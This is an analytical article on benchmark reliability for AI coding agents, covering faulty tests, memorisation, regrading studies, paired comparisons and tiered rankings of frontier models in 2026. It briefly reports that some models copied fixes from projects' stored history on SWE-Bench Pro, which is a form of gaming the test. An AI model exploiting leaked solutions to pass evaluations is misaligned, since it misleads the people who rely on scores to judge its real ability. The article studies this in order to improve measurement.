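Weak tests explain part of the excess on SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers listed low test coverage, which makes a task easier to pass, as the main flaw in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Counting those tasks as passable raises the limit from 65.9% to 75.4%, so a model that scores 80.3% must still have passed at least 36 of the other 180 flawed tasks. Weak tests can't explain much on SWE-bench Verified, because 75 of its 82 flawed problems had tests that were too demanding.

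The remaining explanation is memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter, which the problem statement didn't mention. It also reasoned that the code was probably older than the parameter and that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model had apparently learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. That is different from reciting the gold patch, and a programmer who had read the same notes could have made the same guess. But the information dates from after the code, so a model that had learned less about later versions of Django could write an equally good solution to the stated problem and fail.

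OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 successes depended on memory. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed problems and GPT-5.2 solved no other flawed ones, it passed 38% of them. Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 82% of them. A model would be very unlikely to guess unstated requirements that often, so either memory helped or the reviewers called too many tasks nearly impossible. Anthropic's own filter also flagged hard problems that Mythos Preview may have memorized. Testers could separate guessing from memory with new tasks that have the same kinds of flaw, since a model that guesses well would do well on those too.

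### How faulty tests shrink or reverse a gap

Suppose a model correctly solves a share t of the tasks. The tests reject a share r of its correct solutions and accept a share a of its incorrect ones. Its score is then

S = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a.

If r and a are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − r − a)(t₁ − t₂).

In May 2026, Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 random tasks from each of the two benchmarks and ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each task. An AI judge then decided whether each solution worked. For SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve gives error rates of 8% for accepting wrong solutions and 25% for rejecting correct ones. VentureBeat gives the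 corresponding rates for DeepSWE as 0.3% and 1.1%.

With r = 0.25 and a = 0.08, only 67% of a real gap between two models remains in their scores. The distortion can be worse if one model has learned more of the hidden requirements, because the tests then reject fewer of its correct solutions.

| Tasks really solved | Correct solutions rejected | Scores | Lead of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
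| 80% and 70% | 25% for both | 61.6% and 54.9% | 6.7 points |
| 80% and 70% | 25% and 10% | 61.6% and 65.4% | −3.8 points |
| 80% and 80% | 25% and 10% | 61.6% and 73.6% | −12.0 points |

In the second row, the weaker model scores higher because the tests reject fewer of its correct solutions. Broken tasks reward exposure in this way because a model only needs to remember a name or feature that the tests check for, not the solution, which it may be able to work out anyway.

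Datacurve's error rates are uncertain. The company was comparing its own benchmark with a rival benchmark, and it used an AI model as the judge. With a sample of 30 tasks, the 25% figure has a standard error of up to about eight points. At a 25% rejection rate, even a perfect programmer would average 75%, and frontier models have scored higher than that on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Grading the same answers again

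Researchers can measure the effect directly by repairing the tests and regrading models' existing solutions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. When a solution that had passed the original tests behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers examined it by hand. In one task, a charting library must handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test removed values from both at once. A solution from IBM's coding agent passed that test but crashed when only one input had missing data.

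The extra tests exposed 26 tasks with insufficient coverage. The researchers also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had mistaken explanatory lines in the log for test names. Together, these changes reversed 169 passes across 45 coding agents (combinations of a model and a harness), an average of fewer than four per agent. Even so, 11 of the 45 ranks changed. Amazon's agent had led the benchmark with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

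SWE-bench has another weakness, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the original issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on the solutions of three agents:

| Agent | Original score | Score with all the project's tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% |
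| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Every score fell by about four or five points, but the ranking stayed the same. The gap between first and third place shrank from 9.2 points to 7.8. The weak tests had slightly inflated the gaps because agents with more passes had more that could be overturned.

Next, the same researchers had an AI model write tests to detect differences in behavior between passing solutions and the gold patch. They found differences in 29.6% of the solutions. Rejecting all of these would cut LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2, but would be too harsh. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious solutions by hand and found 22 wrong and four right. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the correct behavior. They estimate that 11% of all passing solutions are wrong, which made the three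 scores about six points too high.

Stronger tests can change the ranking more than the *UTBoost* tests did. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for *UTBoost*. But strengthened tests can also fit a particular solution too closely. This initially happened for 53 tasks, and the researchers had to correct the tests.

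*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) did the opposite and estimated what would happen if overly strict tests on SWE-bench Verified were looser. It counted every failure that the change could reverse as a success, so its figures are upper estimates. These are some of the leading entries:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Solved with looser tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 437 | 1st to 3rd |
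| Trae, with Doubao Seed Code | 394 | 439 | 3rd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 438 | 6th to 2nd |
| Warp | 378 | 432 | 9th to 5th |
| JoyCode | 373 | 406 | 14th to 24th |

The top 19 entries were originally within 27 tasks of each other, and looser tests would have given each of them between 33 and 54 more. Even the smallest of those gains is larger than the original gap between the highest and lowest entries. Atlassian's agent would move from 12 tasks behind Sonar's to one ahead. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest of the 19 would grow only from 27 tasks to 33, so the strict tests affected the order much more than the spread.

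None of these four studies found that faulty tests had hidden a large gap between the leaders, but they show that a ranking decided by a point or two can depend on which faults a benchmark contains. However, the studies compare agents, several of which use the same model, so part of each gap comes from the harness.

The one comparison of frontier models run by a single company comes from Anthropic, which reran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the maintainers' latest corrections and time limits about four times as long. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4, in Codex, rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the gap grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. The wider gap fits the idea that faulty tasks had compressed the scores, but the increase amounts to fewer than three of the 89 tasks, and the longer time limits may have caused it.

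### Which tasks do auditors look at?

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 tended to fail. Auditors who start from failures will mostly find tests that reject good solutions, and will miss tests that accept bad ones. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and the total number of broken tasks may be well above 82. In the LessWrong post, which used a random sample of tasks, lenient tests were the most common fault found.

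*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of the benchmark, shows how much an audit of failed attempts can miss. An AI judge that studied failed attempts flagged 54 tasks. A second check, in which an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running anything and a person reviewed the results, flagged 161. Together the checks flagged 200 tasks, so the first missed 73% of them. The new edition repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, leaving 642. The share repaired or removed, 66%, is about twice the share that OpenAI judged broken, though some repairs may not have changed any scores.

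OpenAI also competes on these leaderboards. When it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its GPT-5.2 was 0.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was about 15 points below Claude Fable 5's. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June, because some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored history. According to The Decoder, the switch raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. So OpenAI's models stood to gain from the benchmark's retirement. That is a reason to check the audits but not to dismiss them, since people with no stake in OpenAI's ranking found the same kinds of fault.

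OpenAI's audit is difficult to check in detail. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate the spring 2026 scores on the 418 problems that the audit did not find faulty. If none of the five models solved any of the 82 flawed problems, the largest gap between them would grow only from 0.8 points to 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 would be five points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the other 418 only if GPT-5.2 had solved about 17 more of the flawed problems than Opus 4.6 did. That is possible if GPT-5.2's 31 near-impossible successes were the only flawed problems it solved and Opus 4.6 solved no more than 14.

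## Are the leading models in fact about equally good at coding?

Leaked, easy or faulty problems can make unequal models look alike, but equally good models will also get similar scores. There are reasons to expect the leading companies' models to be about equally good. The companies can all train on the same public code, and most now follow that with reinforcement learning, though they keep their exact methods secret. No company keeps a lead for long. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

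### The case for equal ability

Artificial Analysis gives three tests equal weight in its Coding Agent Index. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 software engineering tasks from FrontierCode 2.0, 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 questions about existing code from SWE Atlas. Each model gets three attempts per task.

The top model on this index has changed quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 first in early September 2026 with 70, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all at about 67. For late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 59. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate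 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 59 and both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 58. Opus 5.5 and Carbon each scored four points lower in November than in October, probably because the index had switched to newer versions of its tests, so only scores from the same month are comparable.

Neon's one-point lead over Fable 5.2 is too small to show that it is better at coding. With this many tasks, the choice of tasks alone could give an index score a standard error of up to 2.9 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models has about the same standard error, so Neon could be nearly five points worse than Fable 5.2 or almost seven points better. Artificial Analysis also ran each model in its own developer's harness, so the scores measure the model and harness together.

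*SWE Atlas* found a similar tie between two older models. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI ran its 284 tasks in a minimal harness that gives every model only a command line. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 38.0%. In their developers' own harnesses, GPT-5.4 led by 43.5% to 41.9%. The paper gives a 95% range of plus or minus 3.3 points for these scores, but it counts three attempts at one task as attempts at three different tasks. A range that allows for the choice of tasks would be closer to plus or minus five points.

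The strongest models of a given month often tie on tests of different designs, including some on which they score far below the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also scored within a point of each other on SWE-rebench's new issues. If contamination or easy problems were the only reason for close scores, the gaps on these tests should have been wider.

### Three models that tied on bug fixes

Some models that tie on one benchmark score differently when the work changes. Three of the five models that were within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026 were also tested on *SWE Atlas*, which covers three kinds of work. A model answering a question about a project usually has to run the software and report what happens. A model writing tests has to produce ones that pass on working code and fail when the researchers replace that code with an empty stub. A model reorganising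 code has to improve the structure without changing what the program does. An AI judge also checks each answer against a list of requirements that experts wrote.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (developer's score) | SWE Atlas, all tasks | Questions (124) | Writing tests (90) | Reorganising code (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 31.8% | 30.0% | 36.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 29.8% | 34.0% |
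| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 18.6% | 19.5% |

The *SWE Atlas* scores all come from the minimal harness. Opus 4.6 leads MiniMax M2.5 by 0.6 points on the old benchmark and by 16.6 points, or about six standard errors, on *SWE Atlas*. The two models are clearly not equal across software engineering as a whole.

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ mainly on questions about code, where Opus leads by 16.5 points, or about four standard errors. Gemini leads by 4.4 points on reorganising code, which could easily be chance. The pattern is similar in the companies' own harnesses, where Gemini trails by 17 points on questions and by less than two on reorganising code.

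*SWE Atlas* is also harder than SWE-bench Verified, so these results could mean that the models scored alike on SWE-bench Verified because its problems were easy. But the same three models scored within five points of each other on its longest tasks too. Together, the results suggest that the models were about equally good at fixing bugs in Python projects and unequal at other work, although 42 long tasks are too few to be sure.

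### Would a maintainer accept the code?

FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Its first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet, and lesser points of quality. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points.

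One task in Cognition's announcement shows how strict this is. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and print every warning with it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary hidden test would probably pass the solution. But it misses a blocker, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could send the first line somewhere different from the rest.

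Cognition released a second version in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the grading puts more weight on thoroughness. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
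| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

All six models were within eight points of each other on the older version. On the new one, the top two, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are still close, and the other four are at least 14 points behind them. With 132 tasks, as in Artificial Analysis' version, the standard error of a gap would be about four points. The top two could be equal, but chance is unlikely to explain why the other four are so far behind.

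A ceiling effect doesn't explain it either. A test separates models best when they score near 50%, so version 1.1 was not too easy for any of the six. If version 2.0 had been harder by the same amount for every model, the logistic formula predicts that Gemini 4 Argon would have fallen to about 39% when Opus 5.5 fell to 45.5%, but Gemini fell to 26.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may be better at large changes in particular, or at meeting requirements that nobody stated. Or some developers may have adapted their models to version 1.1. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but it invited other companies to have their models evaluated, and a company that sees its scores can keep the version of a model that does best.

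Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the coding agent Devin and launched its own model, SWE-2, in September (Four Signals, *Cognition launches new SWE-2 model, Rivaling Fable 5.1 and GPT-Astra*, 2026). But SWE-2 fell from third place on the old version of the test to last on the new one, so Cognition does not seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model.

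### Equal totals, different problems

Even when two models have the same score, they may be good at different things. Suppose a test has 50 bug fixes and 50 tasks that involve reorganising code:

| Model | Bug fixes solved | Reorganising tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 80% |
| B | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 80% |

A company whose work is nine-tenths bug fixes could expect A to solve about 93% of its tasks (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 64%) and B about 67%. The models tie only because the test has an even mix of tasks, and a few more bug fixes would put A ahead.

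Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 of the 95 tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, which the data company Snorkel AI runs, but they solved different sets of tasks. Thirteen tasks were solved by all three models, 18 by exactly two and 24 by only one. On average, two of these models had 19 of their 33 solved tasks in common. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 11 or 12.

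Part of this difference is probably inconsistency, because a model also disagrees with itself from one run to the next. The *SWE Atlas* results show roughly how much. In Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of the tasks on an average attempt but only 29.2% on all three attempts. The remaining 14.3% are tasks that it solved in an average attempt but failed in at least one of the other two. A second run would miss half of these tasks if the model always failed only one of the other two attempts, and all of them if it always failed both, so it would miss between 7% and 14% of all tasks. It would also solve about as many tasks that the first run had failed, so two runs of GPT-5.4 would disagree on between 14% and 29% of the tasks.

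Two models got different results on 28 of 95 Senior SWE-Bench tasks, or 29%. That is at the top of the range for two runs of the same model, although that range comes from different tasks. The models probably differ in which tasks they can solve, but by less than the 29% suggests.

Repeated attempts and other ways of grading separate the three models a little. Ehrenberg reports that Fable 5 solved the most tasks at least once in three attempts and also the most tasks on all three, so it may be slightly better than the tie on single attempts suggests. When the graders checked only whether the code worked, Opus 5 solved 59 of the 95 tasks (62.1%), but 26 of those solutions failed when quality also counted. Much of its lead in working code came from tasks that require investigating a fault before fixing it, where it scored eight points higher than the other two. The benchmark averages the verdicts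 of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model to offset any preference a judge has for its own maker's models.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that models with similar scores also fail in different ways. They had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the requirements that models missed on *SWE Atlas*'s questions. GPT models mostly left out part of the answer. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. It set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and showed one going to the wrong person. It failed because it never tested what happens when no contact matches. Claude models more often explained the code without running it, which accounted for 46% of their missed requirements. A programmer could learn more by asking both models than by asking only one.

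It is harder to show that one model is better at a particular kind of task. With each model in its own developer's harness, GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.7 by 5.9 points at writing tests, and Opus 4.7 led by 4.3 points at reorganising code. In the common harness, Opus 4.7 led by 3.3 points at writing tests, and the two were level at reorganising code. Each category has at most 90 tasks, so a difference of this size is little more than one standard error. These apparent differences in skill may come from chance or the harness.

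Whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 is better at coding depends on the benchmark, and each has beaten the other by a margin that chance can't easily explain. In DeepSWE, the tasks on which GPT-5.5 did better outnumbered those on which Opus 4.8 did better by more than two to one. But Opus 4.8 led by six points, about three and a half standard errors, on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's harness. It was also ahead by a single task on Senior SWE-Bench, 30.5% to 29.5%, and by less than two standard errors on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. Such reversals would occur if the models had different skills, though contamination of SWE-bench Verified and differences in harness may have contributed.

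### Coding ability and general ability

Models that are close in general ability can differ in coding. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. The scores below come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | All benchmarks | Software engineering | Difference |
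|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | +3 |

The last column roughly measures what remains after subtracting general ability. GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering, so Fable 5.1 is five points stronger in software engineering relative to its general level. Astra makes up the difference in mathematics, where it scored a record 170. Differences of two or three points may be within the index's error, so this result alone is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is the better programmer.

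Two other testers found a similar pattern in Astra's successor. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index and took second place, but its coding score did not improve. Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also have a low opinion of its software engineering. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. If its 206 tasks were split evenly, about 19 would test software engineering, and a score near 20% on those would have a standard error of about nine points. Their verdict would be weak evidence alone, but it matches the other two testers' findings.

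The overall GDPx scores also vary more than the coding index scores. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 19.3% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon 10.1%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about one standard error, while Fable 5.2's 6.3-point lead over Neon is more than two. Artificial Analysis had placed Neon a point above Fable 5.2 in coding, but the two results are compatible because most of GDPx isn't coding. The true gap between Fable 5.2 and Neon may be larger, because safety filters stopped Fable 5.2 and Astra from attempting some cybersecurity and biology tasks.

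Kan and colleagues argue that Neon is popular because most people who praise it don't give models hard enough problems to notice the difference. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view of two Anthropic models. Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and prefers Opus 5.5 for editing, but recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. Some of Anthropic's own benchmarks show almost no gain from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, while others show a large one. Both accounts are experienced users' impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the FrontierCode results, in which the models' scores differ more on larger tasks.

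Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in the first round, with an average of 65%. A later round included their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The two leaders may be equally good at this work, but an employer who needs it finished could not rely on either of them. The trial provides little evidence about coding in particular.

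### Equal scores at different prices

If two models are equally able but one costs twice as much, the cheaper one is more useful. In the November results of the Coding Agent Index, the average cost per task was $6.86 for Gemini 4 Neon, $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those averages, $1,000 would pay for about 146 tasks with Neon and 65 with Fable 5.2.

The cheaper model isn't always the better buy, because somebody has to deal with the failures. If a model costs c per task and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs H in a programmer's time, the average total cost per task is

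c + (1 − p)H.

A more expensive model is therefore worth its price if

(p₁ − p₂)H > c₁ − c₂.

Fable 5.2 costs $8.61 more per task than Neon. If it were five percentage points more likely to succeed at some kind of work, the higher price would be worth paying whenever a failure costs more than about $172 ($8.61/0.05). At $500 per failure, those five points would be worth $25 a task, almost three times the difference in price. A five-point advantage for Fable 5.2 is just outside the index's margin of error on its own mix of tasks, but quite possible on a customer's tasks. The tie on the index therefore doesn't show that Neon is the better buy for work in which mistakes are expensive.

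The three models that tied on Senior SWE-Bench each solved 34.7% of the tasks, but at very different costs. The text they generated cost an average of $2.98 per task for Claude Fable 5, $1.80 for Claude Opus 5 and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $8.59, $5.19 and $2.85 per solved task.

Prices also differ within one company's range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. That result alone does not show that Sol can replace Astra for all coding. Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions about existing code,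 because it more often left out important facts. Its total on the Coding Agent Index, which weights three tests equally, fell by only three points. The 14-point drop would have lowered the total by 4.7 points on its own, so the other two scores must have risen by about five points combined. Customers who mostly want explanations of unfamiliar code would find the new Sol noticeably worse, but those who want changes to code might prefer it.

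Artificial Analysis calculates these costs from list prices for individual requests, but many programmers pay a flat subscription. List prices can also change quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, launched at half price, and that discount was due to end on 30 November. Safety filters can also affect scores. If a model refuses a task in the index, the attempt may end, or another model, such as Claude Opus 5, may finish it. If another model finishes it, part of the first model's score comes from the other model's work, and a customer who hasn't set up the same replacement will get worse results.

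## How should models be ranked when their scores are close?

Anyone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores can check the possible explanations one at a time.

| Step | Result | Likely reason the scores were close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run both models in one harness | A gap opens | Different harnesses |
| 2. Count the problems that only one model solves | The range of plausible gaps is wide | Too few problems to tell |
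| 3. Repair or drop broken tasks and regrade | A gap opens | Faulty tests |
| 4. Compare old problems with fresh ones of equal difficulty | A gap opens on the fresh ones | Contamination |
| 5. Compare easy problems with hard ones of equal exposure | A gap opens on the hard ones | Easy problems |
| 6. Rank in tiers, or report no ranking | No gap opened and the range is narrow | Equal ability |

Chance can open a gap at any step, so every apparent change needs the test in step 2.

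### A worked case: GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash

OpenAI and Google released these models in early September 2026 and reported DeepSWE scores of 74.1% and 73.7%. As Marie pointed out, such launch scores come from separate experiments. The public DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model in one harness, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models were still within 0.9 points on it in early October. The use of different harnesses at launch therefore probably did not hide a gap between the models, though the shared harness may suit Flash better.

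A gap of 0.9 points is one of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Without results for each task, a paired comparison is impossible, but Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 4.2 points. Astra could be seven points worse than Flash or nine points better. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes publishing a ratio with every gap:

q = N/N*,

where N is the number of problems in the test and N* is the number it would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The ratio equals (z/2.8)², where z is the gap divided by its standard error. Here z is about 0.2 and q is about 0.006, so DeepSWE would need roughly 20,000 tasks.

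Datacurve estimates that DeepSWE's grading errors are about 1% or less, which leaves little to repair. SWE-Bench Pro had far more faults, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports scores for Astra and Flash on a repaired version. Its engineers corrected the instructions and left the hidden tests alone, apart from one added check. For each flagged task they corrected, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new instructions. Astra solved 96.9% of the 642 tasks and Flash 94.9%, so their scores are close even on the repaired benchmark.

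Astra's 13-task lead on that version doesn't prove much. Astra ran in Codex and Flash in a minimal harness, which breaks the rule in step 1. Flash also failed 13 tasks after reaching the 50-minute limit, and it might have tied Astra with more time.

To get fresh problems, Vrdoljak and colleagues at the freelance network Toptal had engineers write 100 change requests for projects they knew well. Most requests start from code dated August or September 2026, and nobody had published the solutions. The median request has 148 words, and the median solution adds or removes 471 lines. Graders award partial credit but cap the score if a change lacks something essential. Astra scored 63.7% and Flash 40.0%. That gap is more than six standard errors even without a paired comparison, and q is above five.

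Differences in method, as well as contamination, could explain why the gap is so much wider than on DeepSWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks for their difficulty, gave partial credit and let each model use the tools its developer designed it for. DeepSWE's tasks were also newly written, although companies had months to tune their models to that benchmark before September. A fair test of contamination would need older tasks of the same size and difficulty, graded in the same way.

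Step 5 gives a clearer result. Of the 51 hard tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Astra solved 46 and Flash solved 30. Even if the models never failed the same hard task, and so disagreed on 26, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 5 would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. On the other 591 tasks, their totals imply that Astra solved about 576 and Flash about 579. All the tasks come from the same public projects and predate both models, so exposure was probably similar. Easy tasks therefore account for much of the closeness on this benchmark.

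The hard group may exaggerate the difference, because a task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. If Flash's family was one of the five, its own failures helped select the tasks. The harness may also affect the results. When the researchers ran three open models in three harnesses each, Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of the hard tasks, while the other two models' totals varied by no more than four tasks.

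These results justify ranking Astra above Flash for large changes to unfamiliar code, but they don't support ranking the two for smaller, clearly specified tasks. Astra's lead of almost 39 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in OpenAI's table, also supports ranking it higher for harder work. The near-tie on DeepSWE remains unexplained. A ceiling effect is possible even with scores near 72%, and results for each task could show whether there was one.

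### The cost of better evidence

Fresh problems are scarce and vary in difficulty. SWE-rebench had only 48 new tasks from January 2026, according to AI-Radar, and 57 from February.

Private problems can stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. They are also expensive to license or write, so private tests tend to be small. On Real-SWE's ten tasks, Astra led Flash by 2.6 points, with a standard error of up to 15 points.

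Rewriting old problems is a third option, but the new version may be harder, and SchrodingerRepo's check for this was too small to be conclusive. A tester who can use only one option should probably choose fresh problems and pool several months of them.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Vrdoljak and colleagues sort their seven models into four tiers, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the first, Claude Fable 5.1 in the second, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the third, and three other models in the fourth. Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than Astra, but the 95% range for its lead is −1.4 to +9.7 points, which includes zero.

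Models in the same tier can still suit different users. Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Astra is the safer choice for a user who will accept the first answer, and Opus 5.5 is better for a user who can check several answers.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives a rule for forming tiers. The highest-scoring entry leads the first tier. Each lower entry joins the current tier unless a paired comparison finds it significantly worse than its leader, in which case it leads a new tier. The paper applies this rule to the top 30 entries on the July 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, each of which combines a model with a harness.

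| Tier | Problems solved, of 500 | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

None of the 29 pairs of neighboring entries differed significantly in score. The median gap between neighbors was one problem, while the median pair had different results on 61 problems. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons reduces the three tiers to two.

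Ranking models in tiers can make a small difference look important. On the leaderboard for the code questions in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark by Raghavendra and colleagues, five entries with scores from 40.8% to 31.2% share second place, while the next entry, at 30.0%, is seventh. This problem is unavoidable because model A may be indistinguishable from model B, and B from C, even when A is clearly better than C.

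Rank intervals avoid fixed boundaries by giving each model a range of possible ranks. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) find this range by counting how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse than each model. In a hypothetical list of ten models, one that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than four could rank anywhere from third to sixth.

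Neuhof and Benjamini also combine the intervals from several tests to predict a model's rank on a new one. They sort the lower and upper limits and discard a share of the most extreme ones. If they allow a 5% chance of error within each test and 5% for differences between tests, the method needs at least 39 tests to give a useful interval. It also assumes that the new test resembles a random draw from the same kind of tests, which is doubtful for coding benchmarks that designers keep making harder.

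### How stable are the rankings?

Removing faulty tasks can move a model many places without changing its relative score much. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. When they removed every task with a major or minor fault from SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries kept their places, but others moved by up to eight places. After the removal, the entries in fourth to fifteenth place were within 0.8 points of each other, or at most four tasks. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, entries moved less, mostly by one or two places.

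Regrading has a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues regraded solutions with stronger tests, 18 of 44 ranks changed on SWE-bench Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, which has more problems. Replacing the problems can have a larger effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked third among seven models on DeepSWE but sixth on the tasks that Toptal's engineers wrote.

Two models can also swap places depending on how many attempts they get. In the February SWE-rebench results that AI Productivity lists, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 65.3% to 62.3% on a single attempt, but Gemini leads by 75.4% to 70.2% with five attempts. The gaps are only two or three of the 57 tasks.

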